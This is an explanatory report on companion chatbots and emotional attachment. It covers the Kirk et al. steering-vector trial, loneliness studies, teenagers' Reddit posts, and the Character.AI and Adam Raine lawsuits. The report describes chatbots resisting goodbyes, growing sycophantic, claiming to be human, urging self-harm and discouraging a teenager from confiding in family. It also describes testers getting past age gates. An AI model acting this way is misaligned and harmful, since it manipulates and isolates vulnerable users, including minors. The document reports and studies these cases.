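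Hiniker and colleagues use a different classification, with seven patterns that exploit people's urge to look after relationships. Two of them, coaxing users to keep talking and soliciting care, cover most of the farewell tactics. Another is baiting users into arguments, which may explain how users' anger can make money for an app. One user told them that arguing with a companion used up the free messages quickly, "and then you have to pay". On an app with that kind of limit, even a short burst of angry replies has some commercial value.

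Most American bills on companion chatbots focus on reminding users that they are talking to an AI, according to Karpas. Michal Luria, one of the taxonomy's three authors, objects that knowing this doesn't stop people from responding socially. The courteous goodbyes to Jessie support that objection. Joshi and colleagues instead recommend that chatbots let conversations end by default, never answer a goodbye with simulated distress, and give users a way to report a chatbot that keeps resisting. Companies could check the first two recommendations with an audit like the Harvard one, which needed only 200 short conversations per app. They could then repeat the audit with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

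## Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

The farewell experiments gave people 15 minutes with a chatbot, which is too short for anyone to grow attached to it or tire of it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for a month in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers, mostly from Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 adults talked to it once and answered more questions about a month later.

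### A dial inside the model

A developer who wants a warmer chatbot can simply instruct it to be friendly. But it is hard to give half of that instruction, and a user can undo it by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal numbers instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works from. A steering vector is another list of the same length that the software adds at one layer:

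h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the original activations, v is the steering vector, and λ sets how strongly it applies.

To find v, the researchers built nearly 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking replies used humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment in the user. Training adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more probable and subtracting it made the other more probable. Training did not change the underlying model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B.

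Because λ is a number, the researchers could vary it like the dose in a drug trial. They used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged and negative values make it colder and more formal. In a preliminary study of 297 people, ratings of how warm, personal and human-like the chatbot seemed rose steadily with λ, while its replies stayed about as coherent. When simulated users asked a strongly steered model to change its manner, the request had almost no effect.

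Steering the model towards relationships also made it more sycophantic. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a somewhat wider range of λ than the trial used. Some of the participants' apparent response to warmth may therefore be due to the model agreeing with them.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel compelled to keep playing after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which they assessed every Friday by asking participants how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were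 over.

The main analysis compared the two positive doses of relationship-seeking with the two negative ones. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people gradually found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the others more so. A company that judges a warm chatbot by first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people enjoy it a month later. People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

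Attachment did not fade in the same way. Separation distress grew over the four weeks with every version, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking models. Averaged over the month, separation distress was 6.04 points higher with those models, perceived understanding was 10.34 points higher, and reliance was 2.71 points higher. But people's sense that the chatbot understood them declined over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking models. In a good friendship, by contrast, the friends may come to understand each other better as the early excitement fades.

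This is evidence that liking and wanting can separate, but it has weaknesses. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly be a reaction to the ending. Feeling sad that something is over is also milder than craving it. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye. Of those who had used the chatbot for a month, 44% stayed, and their odds of staying were about twice those of people who had used it once. But the share who stayed did not differ significantly overall between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models.

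The results on future use are more convincing. People who used a relationship-seeking model for a month rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 5.83 points higher than people who used a relationship-avoiding one, after adjusting for their initial answers. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this rating a month later.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at whether each person's liking and separation distress rose or fell. For 23% of participants, liking fell while distress rose, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. If the conversations were also about emotional topics, the estimate was one for every 11. The classification used only the direction of change, so a small drop in liking counted as much as a large one, and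 these figures shouldn't be read as diagnoses.

### The most appealing dose

People liked the chatbot most and were most attached to it at a moderate dose (λ = 0.5). Both were lower at the full dose, perhaps because strong displays of emotion from software put people off.

The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same behaviour and found that it had increased between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28, not far below the peak. A company that made its chatbot slightly warmer with each release, and kept whatever users preferred, could reach the dose that produces the most attachment without measuring attachment.

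### What people talked about mattered more than memory

The study also randomly assigned participants to discuss emotional and personal topics, such as health and relationships, or to debate UK policy. The table shows how much each assignment changed the average ratings, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking instead of avoiding | Emotional topics instead of policy |
|---|---|---|
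| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Perceived understanding | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The chatbot's manner affected how much it seemed like a friend more than the topic did, but the topic had a larger effect on how much people relied on it. Reliance was higher for emotional conversations than for policy ones, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Some of this gap may come from how the researchers measured reliance. One of their measures was whether people had used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice that week, and advice about a quarrel with a sister is easier to act on than an argument about rail policy. Even so,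 making a chatbot less warm might not prevent reliance if people still bring it their personal problems.

Half of the participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They clearly noticed its memory, but this memory had no significant effect on their wellbeing or on how much they liked the chatbot, though it did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. The relationship-seeking models seemed more personalised even to people whose chatbot had no memory, so a warm manner may create some of the impression that a chatbot knows its user.

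### A better mood but no better health

People felt slightly better (2.53 points out of 100) immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, though this benefit shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues detected no effect of the relationship-seeking models on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This rules out all but a tiny average effect in this population, but a few people could still have gained or lost a good deal.

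Participants who spent the month discussing emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (0.06 standard deviations). They did no worse than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the researchers suggest that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. This interpretation is tentative because people were not randomly assigned to the month-long study or the single conversation.

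The trial also included persuasion tasks, in which participants discussed moral dilemmas and donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. The results could help show whether attachment makes people easier to persuade, but Kirk and colleagues have left them for a separate paper.

### Why other studies found less loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and colleagues, describes early randomised tests of AI companions. A review of this and later work, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that companions eased loneliness more than YouTube did and about as much as talking to a stranger, but less than daily contact with a human peer.

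These results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues. The experiments that found a benefit were mostly short, and a conversation can relieve loneliness that evening without changing how lonely someone is in general. The comparison also matters, because a companion may easily do better than a video, whereas Kirk and colleagues mainly compared one version of a chatbot with another. If both versions had reduced loneliness equally, that comparison would have shown no difference. In a 21-day trial that the review describes, 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games, and the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

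*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of extended ChatGPT use, a collaboration between OpenAI and MIT. The researchers assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for four weeks, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people talked to it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better than not using one.

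Kirk and colleagues may have found effects on attachment where this trial didn't because they changed the chatbot's behaviour more directly. They also had about 800 people on each side of their main comparison, while Fang and colleagues had roughly 330 for each voice or text condition.

In a newer experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (p = .03) and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most participants had used AI mainly for productivity, and some said they asked other people for help when they couldn't use it. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers. Still,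 the result suggests that a chatbot can replace some human contact even if it doesn't act like a friend.

Year-long studies of adults are less conclusive. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who used chatbots more intensely at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured in-person contact only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced contact or less contact led to more chatbot use.

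In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found that the results depended on the measure they used. With a single question about emotional isolation, greater social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling more disconnected.

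### What teenagers and parents write on Reddit

Most evidence on attachment in teenagers comes from what they choose to tell others. In *What Parents Can See* (2026), Berkane, Bischops and colleagues used a language model to find and classify Reddit posts about young people and AI companions. They analysed 1,489 posts from forums for teenagers and 139 from forums for parents. The percentages below are shares of those posts.

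| What the post mentions | Teenage forums | Parenting forums |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| AI replacing human contact as a risk | 9% | 9% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues think the differences depend on what parents can see. A parent may notice a child typing at two in the morning or find explicit messages in a chat log, but a conversation about falling out with a friend looks ordinary. Parents mostly responded with restrictions (39% of posts) or supervision (37%), and only 3% of posts described using the chatbot with the child.

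Visibility can't be the whole explanation. A quarter of the teenage posts discussed romantic or sexual use, but only 6% mentioned sexual content as a risk, so many teenagers who knew about such use may not have minded it. Parents also tend to post when something has gone wrong, and some of them were writing about much younger children. There were only 139 parenting posts, so the small difference over attachment could easily be due to chance.

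The posts in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* show how the same features can help users and make them dependent. One user practised romantic conversations with a character and then felt able to tell a crush how they felt. Another found it less awkward to try new pronouns with a chatbot than with a person. Others described giving up sleep and schoolwork, having a panic attack when the site was down, or feeling guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot.

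These 3,930 posts can't show how common such experiences are. The researchers' search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, so dependence would be prominent in the sample even if it were rare among teenagers. They also didn't know the writers' ages, so they used a language model to infer whether each writer was probably 13 to 17 from clues such as mentions of teachers, exams and parents. The forums for teenagers that Berkane and colleagues used don't verify age either.

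### Benefits, and which comes first

Results from broader samples seem less alarming. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people in several parts of the world. In the survey, 33% had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had a companion, more than three-quarters of those with companions would still have one.

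In a school-based survey by Myers, Kouros and colleagues, *Adolescents’ Use of AI Chatbots for Social, Emotional and Mental Health Support*, 65% of adolescents believed that AI had helped them or a friend, and 9% reported harmful experiences. Young people interviewed for Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) said that chatbots would not judge them or use their secrets against them. One teenage girl asked a chatbot about her body for this reason. Such accounts are good evidence of why teenagers use chatbots but weaker evidence that chatbots help them, because a teenager can't know how the same week would have gone without one.

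Surveys have also linked emotional use of AI with distress in minors, but they usually question each student only once. One study surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents (average age about 13) twice, and the share classed as dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24%. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence in that study, but that dependence did not predict worse mental health later.

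This suggests that AI use is more a result of adolescents' troubles than a cause of them. But two surveys can miss effects that are slow to appear or limited to a small group, and the study covered AI in general, not companions built to seek a relationship. The review calls long-term evidence on adolescents "especially limited".

### From adults to minors

The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives good reason to distrust first impressions at any age. The adolescents who preferred a relational style in Kim and colleagues' study had only read two short conversations, and their preference might weaken after a month of use. It would also be sensible to check whether teenagers, like the adults in the trial, can become more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less. The size of the effects and the most appealing dose can't be carried over from adults to teenagers. A 13-year-old might find the full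 dose off-putting sooner than an adult would, or not at all.

The lack of any measurable effect on adults' health is an especially weak reason to feel reassured about minors. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes a paper by Arizona State University researchers who are concerned about how adolescents learn to manage relationships. According to the Star-Telegram, they worry that adolescents will have fewer difficult conversations with other people and will come to expect friends to be as available and agreeable as a chatbot. These effects are proposed rather than measured, but if the researchers are right, the harm could appear years later as a lack of practice in managing relationships, which a loneliness questionnaire after four weeks would not detect.

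The adults in the trial also used the chatbot under unusually safe conditions. They had a button for reporting harm, a limit of about ten minutes a day and a fixed end date. One user in the teenage forums described a session of about 40 hours over two days, without sleep or food.

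## Character.AI and its teenage users, from launch to bankruptcy

For most of the three years after its launch, Character.AI set no daily limit or fixed end date on teenagers' use, whereas the adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial had both. Much of the public evidence about minors and companion chatbots comes from lawsuits over this one app, and courts have ruled on very little of it.

### Characters written by other users

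Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas) worked at Google on LaMDA, an early conversational model. They founded Character Technologies in 2021 and opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022.

Anyone can make a character by writing a description, a greeting and some sample conversations, and publish it for others to talk to. The persona persists between sessions, and users can reopen old conversations. A stranger, possibly another teenager, may therefore have created the jealous boyfriend or "therapist" a user talks to, but the company's model writes the replies and the company sets the filters. Users can rate replies from one to four stars, which affects how the character behaves. Chai found that ratings like these did little to lengthen conversations.

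The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI and its founders alleges that the characters "were designed to entice children" and put engagement ahead of their wellbeing. It cites characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, and how closely the chatbots imitate people. The company was open about the imitation, and its help pages told users that "Characters are good at pretending to be real". This supports the claim that the company deliberately made the chatbots humanlike, but it doesn't show that the company wanted children to become dependent on them.

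Kentucky also quotes a 2023 interview in which Shazeer was asked why Google had not released LaMDA. He guessed that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything", and said of Character.AI, "let's just like build this thing and launch as fast as we can". Kentucky treats this as evidence that the founders knew the dangers, but it is better evidence of haste than of knowledge about any particular risk to children.

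### How many users were minors

On 14 October 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general filed a court notice about Character.AI. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes the notice's figures, which come from the company's records by way of Kentucky's complaint. By 13 March 2025, people had created more than 21.6 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million, or just under 10%, had a declared age under 18.

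The real share is probably higher. The states argue that the company lacked adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025 and probably recorded a significant amount of minors' data as adult data. Children under 13 had a reason to claim to be 13, the minimum age in the United States, and teenagers had a reason to claim to be 18 once the company put stricter filters on minors' accounts. However, one person can open several accounts. In Pew's autumn 2025 survey, 9% of American teenagers said they used Character.AI, which would be about two million people. The two figures count different things and may be close by coincidence, but both suggest millions of under-age users.

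### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had spent months in intimate conversations with chatbots on the app, especially one that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. She also alleged that this chatbot drew him into an emotionally dependent and sexual relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers described the conversations as grooming and sexual abuse, according to Dupré's *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026). The company denied that it was complicit in his death.

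Garcia's lawyers argued that the app was a defective product. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to show that a defect made a product unreasonably dangerous and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The alleged defects included the lack of a real age check and characters that claimed to be human. American courts rarely hold publishers responsible for what their words lead someone to do, and families who sued over songs, films and games after a suicide had mostly failed. A missing age check is easier than published words to compare to a physical defect, such as a missing guard on a machine.

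The company's defence relied on those earlier cases. The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots* notes that the company asked the judge to dismiss the suit on free-speech grounds. The company argued that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive a chatbot's output, even though no person wrote it.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about defects in the app itself rather than the ideas expressed in it. She allowed the company to invoke its users' free-speech rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She kept Google in the case and dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

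A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume that the facts alleged by the plaintiff are true. Conway therefore ruled that Garcia could try to prove her claims, without deciding whether they were correct. Conway also left open whether a court could treat a chatbot's output as speech later in this case or in another one.

Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026 (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*) and did not disclose the financial terms. No jury heard the evidence, so it remains undecided whether the app was defective or contributed to Sewell's death. Causation would have been hard to prove because suicide seldom has a single cause and a chat log can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A log is much better evidence of how the app treated a child who said he was in distress.

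### Other families and the states

Two Texas families sued in December 2024. One alleged that a chatbot had brought up self-harm with their 17-year-old son, who then began to harm himself. They also alleged that it had compared his parents' screen time limits to abuse that might drive someone to murder. If so, the chatbot was turning him against the people best placed to notice a problem. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023, alleged that she had confided suicidal thoughts to one character while others engaged her in sexual conversations. The company settled several family suits early in 2026, so these allegations were also never tested at trial.

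Kentucky was the first state to sue, on 8 January 2026. It is seeking a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In October 2026, it filed an unredacted version of its complaint, which alleges that chatbots encouraged self-injury and extreme dieting in 2025. Horwitz points out that it isn't clear how the quoted chats came about. A conversation in which an investigator pushed a chatbot towards self-harm would be weaker evidence than one that a child had started alone. Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children.

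One of Kentucky's examples has a clearer origin, a March 2025 email to the company's help centre. In it, a user reported that a chatbot had mocked the user as a mentally ill "kid" and urged suicide. If the email is genuine, the company was warned directly, but one email doesn't show how common such replies were or how staff responded.

Pennsylvania's medical board brought a narrower case in May 2026, alleging that a character had claimed to be a licensed doctor. Other states had been investigating since Garcia's suit. They told the court that they had found possible violations and tried to negotiate terms with the company, but that it filed for bankruptcy before they reached an agreement.

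### Testers posing as teenagers

Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty about leaked or quoted chats by holding the conversations themselves. For Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), testers posed as teenagers on Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other services, with help from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, which works on mental health and technology. They got past age gates easily, and also got past the protections Character.AI had built for teenagers.

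The testers then got the chatbots to produce sexual role-play, racial stereotypes and suggestions that users harm themselves or others. Chatbots routinely claimed to be real and to have feelings, despite the disclaimers. Darja Djordjevic, a Stanford doctor who worked on the assessment, told The Markup she was surprised by how quickly conversations became sexually explicit. One chatbot would role-play sex between an adult and a minor. Common Sense Media rated the risk to minors "unacceptable" and recommended that nobody under 18 use such companions.

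Nomi's founder said his product is not for minors. A Character.AI spokeswoman said the company took safety seriously and had added protections against conversations about self-harm. Neither company addressed the findings themselves.

This kind of test can show that a safeguard fails, but not how often it fails for ordinary users. The testers were looking for harmful replies, and they didn't publish how many conversations they held or what share went wrong. The Harvard audit of farewells could give a rate for Character.AI because its researchers counted every reply. A low rate would not necessarily be reassuring. If each of the app's roughly 20 million monthly users had one conversation a month, a reply that appeared in one conversation in 10,000 would reach 2,000 people.

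The assessment also warns that companions can worsen conditions such as depression and psychosis. This was a clinical judgement based on what the chatbots wrote, since the testers were not ill and the assessment did not follow real teenagers. Common Sense Media was also campaigning for laws on companion chatbots at the time, which doesn't undermine the transcripts but is a reason to consider the recommendation separately from the findings.

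### From warnings to a ban

Character.AI added protections in stages, beginning around the time of Garcia's suit.

| Date | What the company added | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A pop-up directing some users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line | The characters and the relationship |
| December 2024 | A separate model and stricter filters for minors, a notice after an hour and clearer disclaimers | Adult settings for minors who gave a false age |
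| March 2025 | A weekly email to parents showing time spent and favourite characters | The privacy of the conversations |
| November 2025 | An end to open-ended chat for under-18s | Old chats to read, and features such as Stories |

The early measures dealt mainly with content. They could block an explicit message, but a teenager could still spend the whole evening with a devoted character as long as no message triggered the filter. The filters were also unreliable. Soon after Garcia sued, Dupré and colleagues at the news site Futurism found many characters themed around suicide, some advertised as offering prevention or support. One discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line.

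The disclaimers had a different weakness, because people can respond socially to a chatbot they know is software, as the courteous goodbyes to Jessie showed. The emails to parents reported the hours a child spent with the chatbot, which parents are most likely to notice anyway, but not what the two had written. Showing parents the conversations would have had its own drawback, because some teenagers ask chatbots questions they are afraid to ask at home.

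On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors by late November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day, which it planned to reduce, and it introduced new age checks. According to Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its peers' measures. Ending the conversations went much further than any filter, at least for the minors the company could identify.

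### Whether the ban worked

The best-documented problem is identifying which users are minors. About six weeks after the ban, Kentucky alleged that children could still easily reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate. It also alleged that Stories, in which users set up scenarios between characters, let minors generate explicit, romantic and violent plots. In October 2026, the wider coalition repeated the allegation that children could evade the ban, and added that the ban was voluntary and that a new owner could reverse it.

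These claims are about what a minor could do and don't show how many did. A useful count would be how many of the devices with accounts that declared an age under 18 in October 2025 were running "adult" accounts by January. The company holds device identifiers, so it could probably make a rough estimate, but neither it nor the states appear to have published one. The loopholes alone don't show that the ban failed, because even an easily evaded rule can deter a casual user.

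There is just as little evidence about where minors went. Nearly half of American teenagers still used a chatbot or companion weekly in Common Sense Media's latest survey, so the ban did not end teenage use in general, but the survey did not follow Character.AI's former users. They had plenty of alternatives, including Chai, which was not enforcing its own minimum age, and PolyBuzz and Talkie, which tried to keep users talking after a goodbye about twice as often as Character.AI did. Teenagers might be worse off if they moved to one of those apps and better off if they moved to a group chat with friends, but nobody seems to have measured which was more common.

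No controlled study appears to have examined how minors reacted to losing their characters. The Reddit accounts described earlier include distress at losing access to a companion, but not specifically because of the ban. The closest quantitative evidence comes from adults. De Freitas and colleagues found that after Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users who felt their companion was no longer the same "person" were more likely to mourn it. Teenagers who lost a favourite character in November 2025 could still read their old conversations but could not get new replies, which might have comforted them or made the loss harder to get over.

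Any company that removes minors faces a difficult choice. The most attached minors have the strongest reason to leave, but they will probably find leaving hardest and have the strongest reason to lie about their age. Character.AI took a sensible precaution by tightening its limits over a month, although there is no evidence on whether this helped.

### Bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows a company to keep operating while a court supervises a reorganisation or sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it unable to generate enough cash. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) emphasises the costs and reports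 that the company was still losing a lot of money. Investors had valued it at about $1 billion in 2023.

The company's explanation of its bankruptcy doesn't separate the effect of losing minors as users from the effect of the lawsuits. The bankruptcy therefore doesn't prove that a companion company can't survive without minors, or that lawsuits put this one out of business. Minors held about a tenth of declared accounts, but their share of revenue may have been higher or lower.

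In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned that it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. It also directed users to support resources, presumably because it expected some of them to take the news badly.

Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology. A year earlier, it had demanded that the company remove Disney characters, alleging that the chatbots were sometimes "sexually exploitive" and dangerous to children.

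### The sale of minors' conversations

The chat platform went to a separate bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI chose it to open the bidding. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that a judge approved the company as opening bidder only after Character.AI named the investment firm behind it, Octave Advisors.

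The original offer was for $10 million and included users' chat histories. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that the offer didn't require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections or restrict how the buyer could use or share the data. The data included location details and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The buyer could therefore have received a teenager's disclosures about self-harm or an eating disorder along with a label marking that teenager as vulnerable. Williams and colleagues' simulations suggest why this matters, since their chatbot learned to treat susceptible users differently from everyone else. There is no evidence that the bidder planned to use the data this way.

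Forty-two attorneys general objected in late November, and *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out their case. Federal law bars companies from sharing the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission, and Character.AI's privacy policy had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". For users aged 13 to 17, the states relied more on that promise and on state law.

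The promise may be weaker than it sounds. Bankruptcy law gives customers' data extra protection when a company has promised not to transfer it, but Bot Mutiny argues that Character.AI's policy expressly allowed transfers. The court still ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to review the sale. In *Keeping Kids Safe*, Nguyen (2026) credits that order to pressure from Oregon's attorney general.

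The states also wanted any buyer to accept conditions, of which Rijo (2026) counts nine in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. They included age checks that don't rely on a declared birthdate, limits on open-ended chat for minors, and no use of conversations for training beyond what users and parents had validly agreed to. The conditions would make the company's voluntary ban binding on its successor.

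On 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company also stated in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or data. Adults' chat histories would transfer so that they could continue their conversations. The court had not yet approved the sale and had scheduled a hearing on it for 7 and 8 December.

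Excluding minors' accounts from the sale meets one of the states' main demands, but it depends on the same age records as the ban. A 15-year-old who entered a false birthdate to keep talking to a character may still be listed as an adult. If so, the conversations would go to the buyer with everyone else's.

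## ChatGPT after the death of Adam Raine

People go to Character.AI for characters to talk to, but many teenagers start using ChatGPT for practical tasks such as homework. More than half of American teenagers have used it, far more than any other chatbot, according to ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). A lawsuit over the death of one user, Adam Raine, describes in unusual detail how a general assistant can become a confidant.

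### From geometry to a "primary lifeline"

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their complaint quotes many of his chats with ChatGPT, but the family's lawyers chose the extracts, and its claims about OpenAI's motives are allegations.

According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. He also asked it about universities and the rules for teenage drivers. Late that autumn, he asked why he felt lonely and bored but not sad. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked if he wanted to explore his feelings further. A sympathetic teacher might have responded similarly, but would probably also have told someone. By March 2025, the complaint alleges, he was averaging 3.7 hours a day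 on ChatGPT, often until after 2 a.m.

The Raines blame several design features, including ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI had turned on by default and Adam left on. They allege that ChatGPT stored his values, tastes and beliefs and used them to write replies that would appeal to him. They also allege that it had recorded that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". If so, those two facts should have prompted more caution.

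The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT validated whatever Adam told it. When he said life was meaningless, it answered that this mindset "makes sense in its own dark way". A good listener accepts a person's feelings, but ChatGPT also seemed to endorse the conclusion Adam had drawn from his.

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". Adam later wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to, and proposed making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". The complaint also alleges that it gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a suicide note.

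OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for harmful content, allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Weekly flags rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025, but the software never stopped a conversation. The Raines contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted books. The software also allegedly missed the danger in the last photograph Adam uploaded, scoring it 0% for self-harm risk.

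### Whether OpenAI loosened its rules

The *First Amended Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) also alleges that OpenAI deliberately weakened its safeguards. According to the complaint, ChatGPT originally had to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or leave the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April.

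The timing doesn't show that the February change caused this rise. By the family's own account, ChatGPT was already discussing methods with him in January. OpenAI also describes the earlier rules differently. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. There is a reasonable case for a chatbot staying in the conversation, because a flat refusal could leave a suicidal teenager alone. But it then has to keep withholding dangerous information and encouraging the teenager to seek help from other people, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT did neither reliably.

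### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

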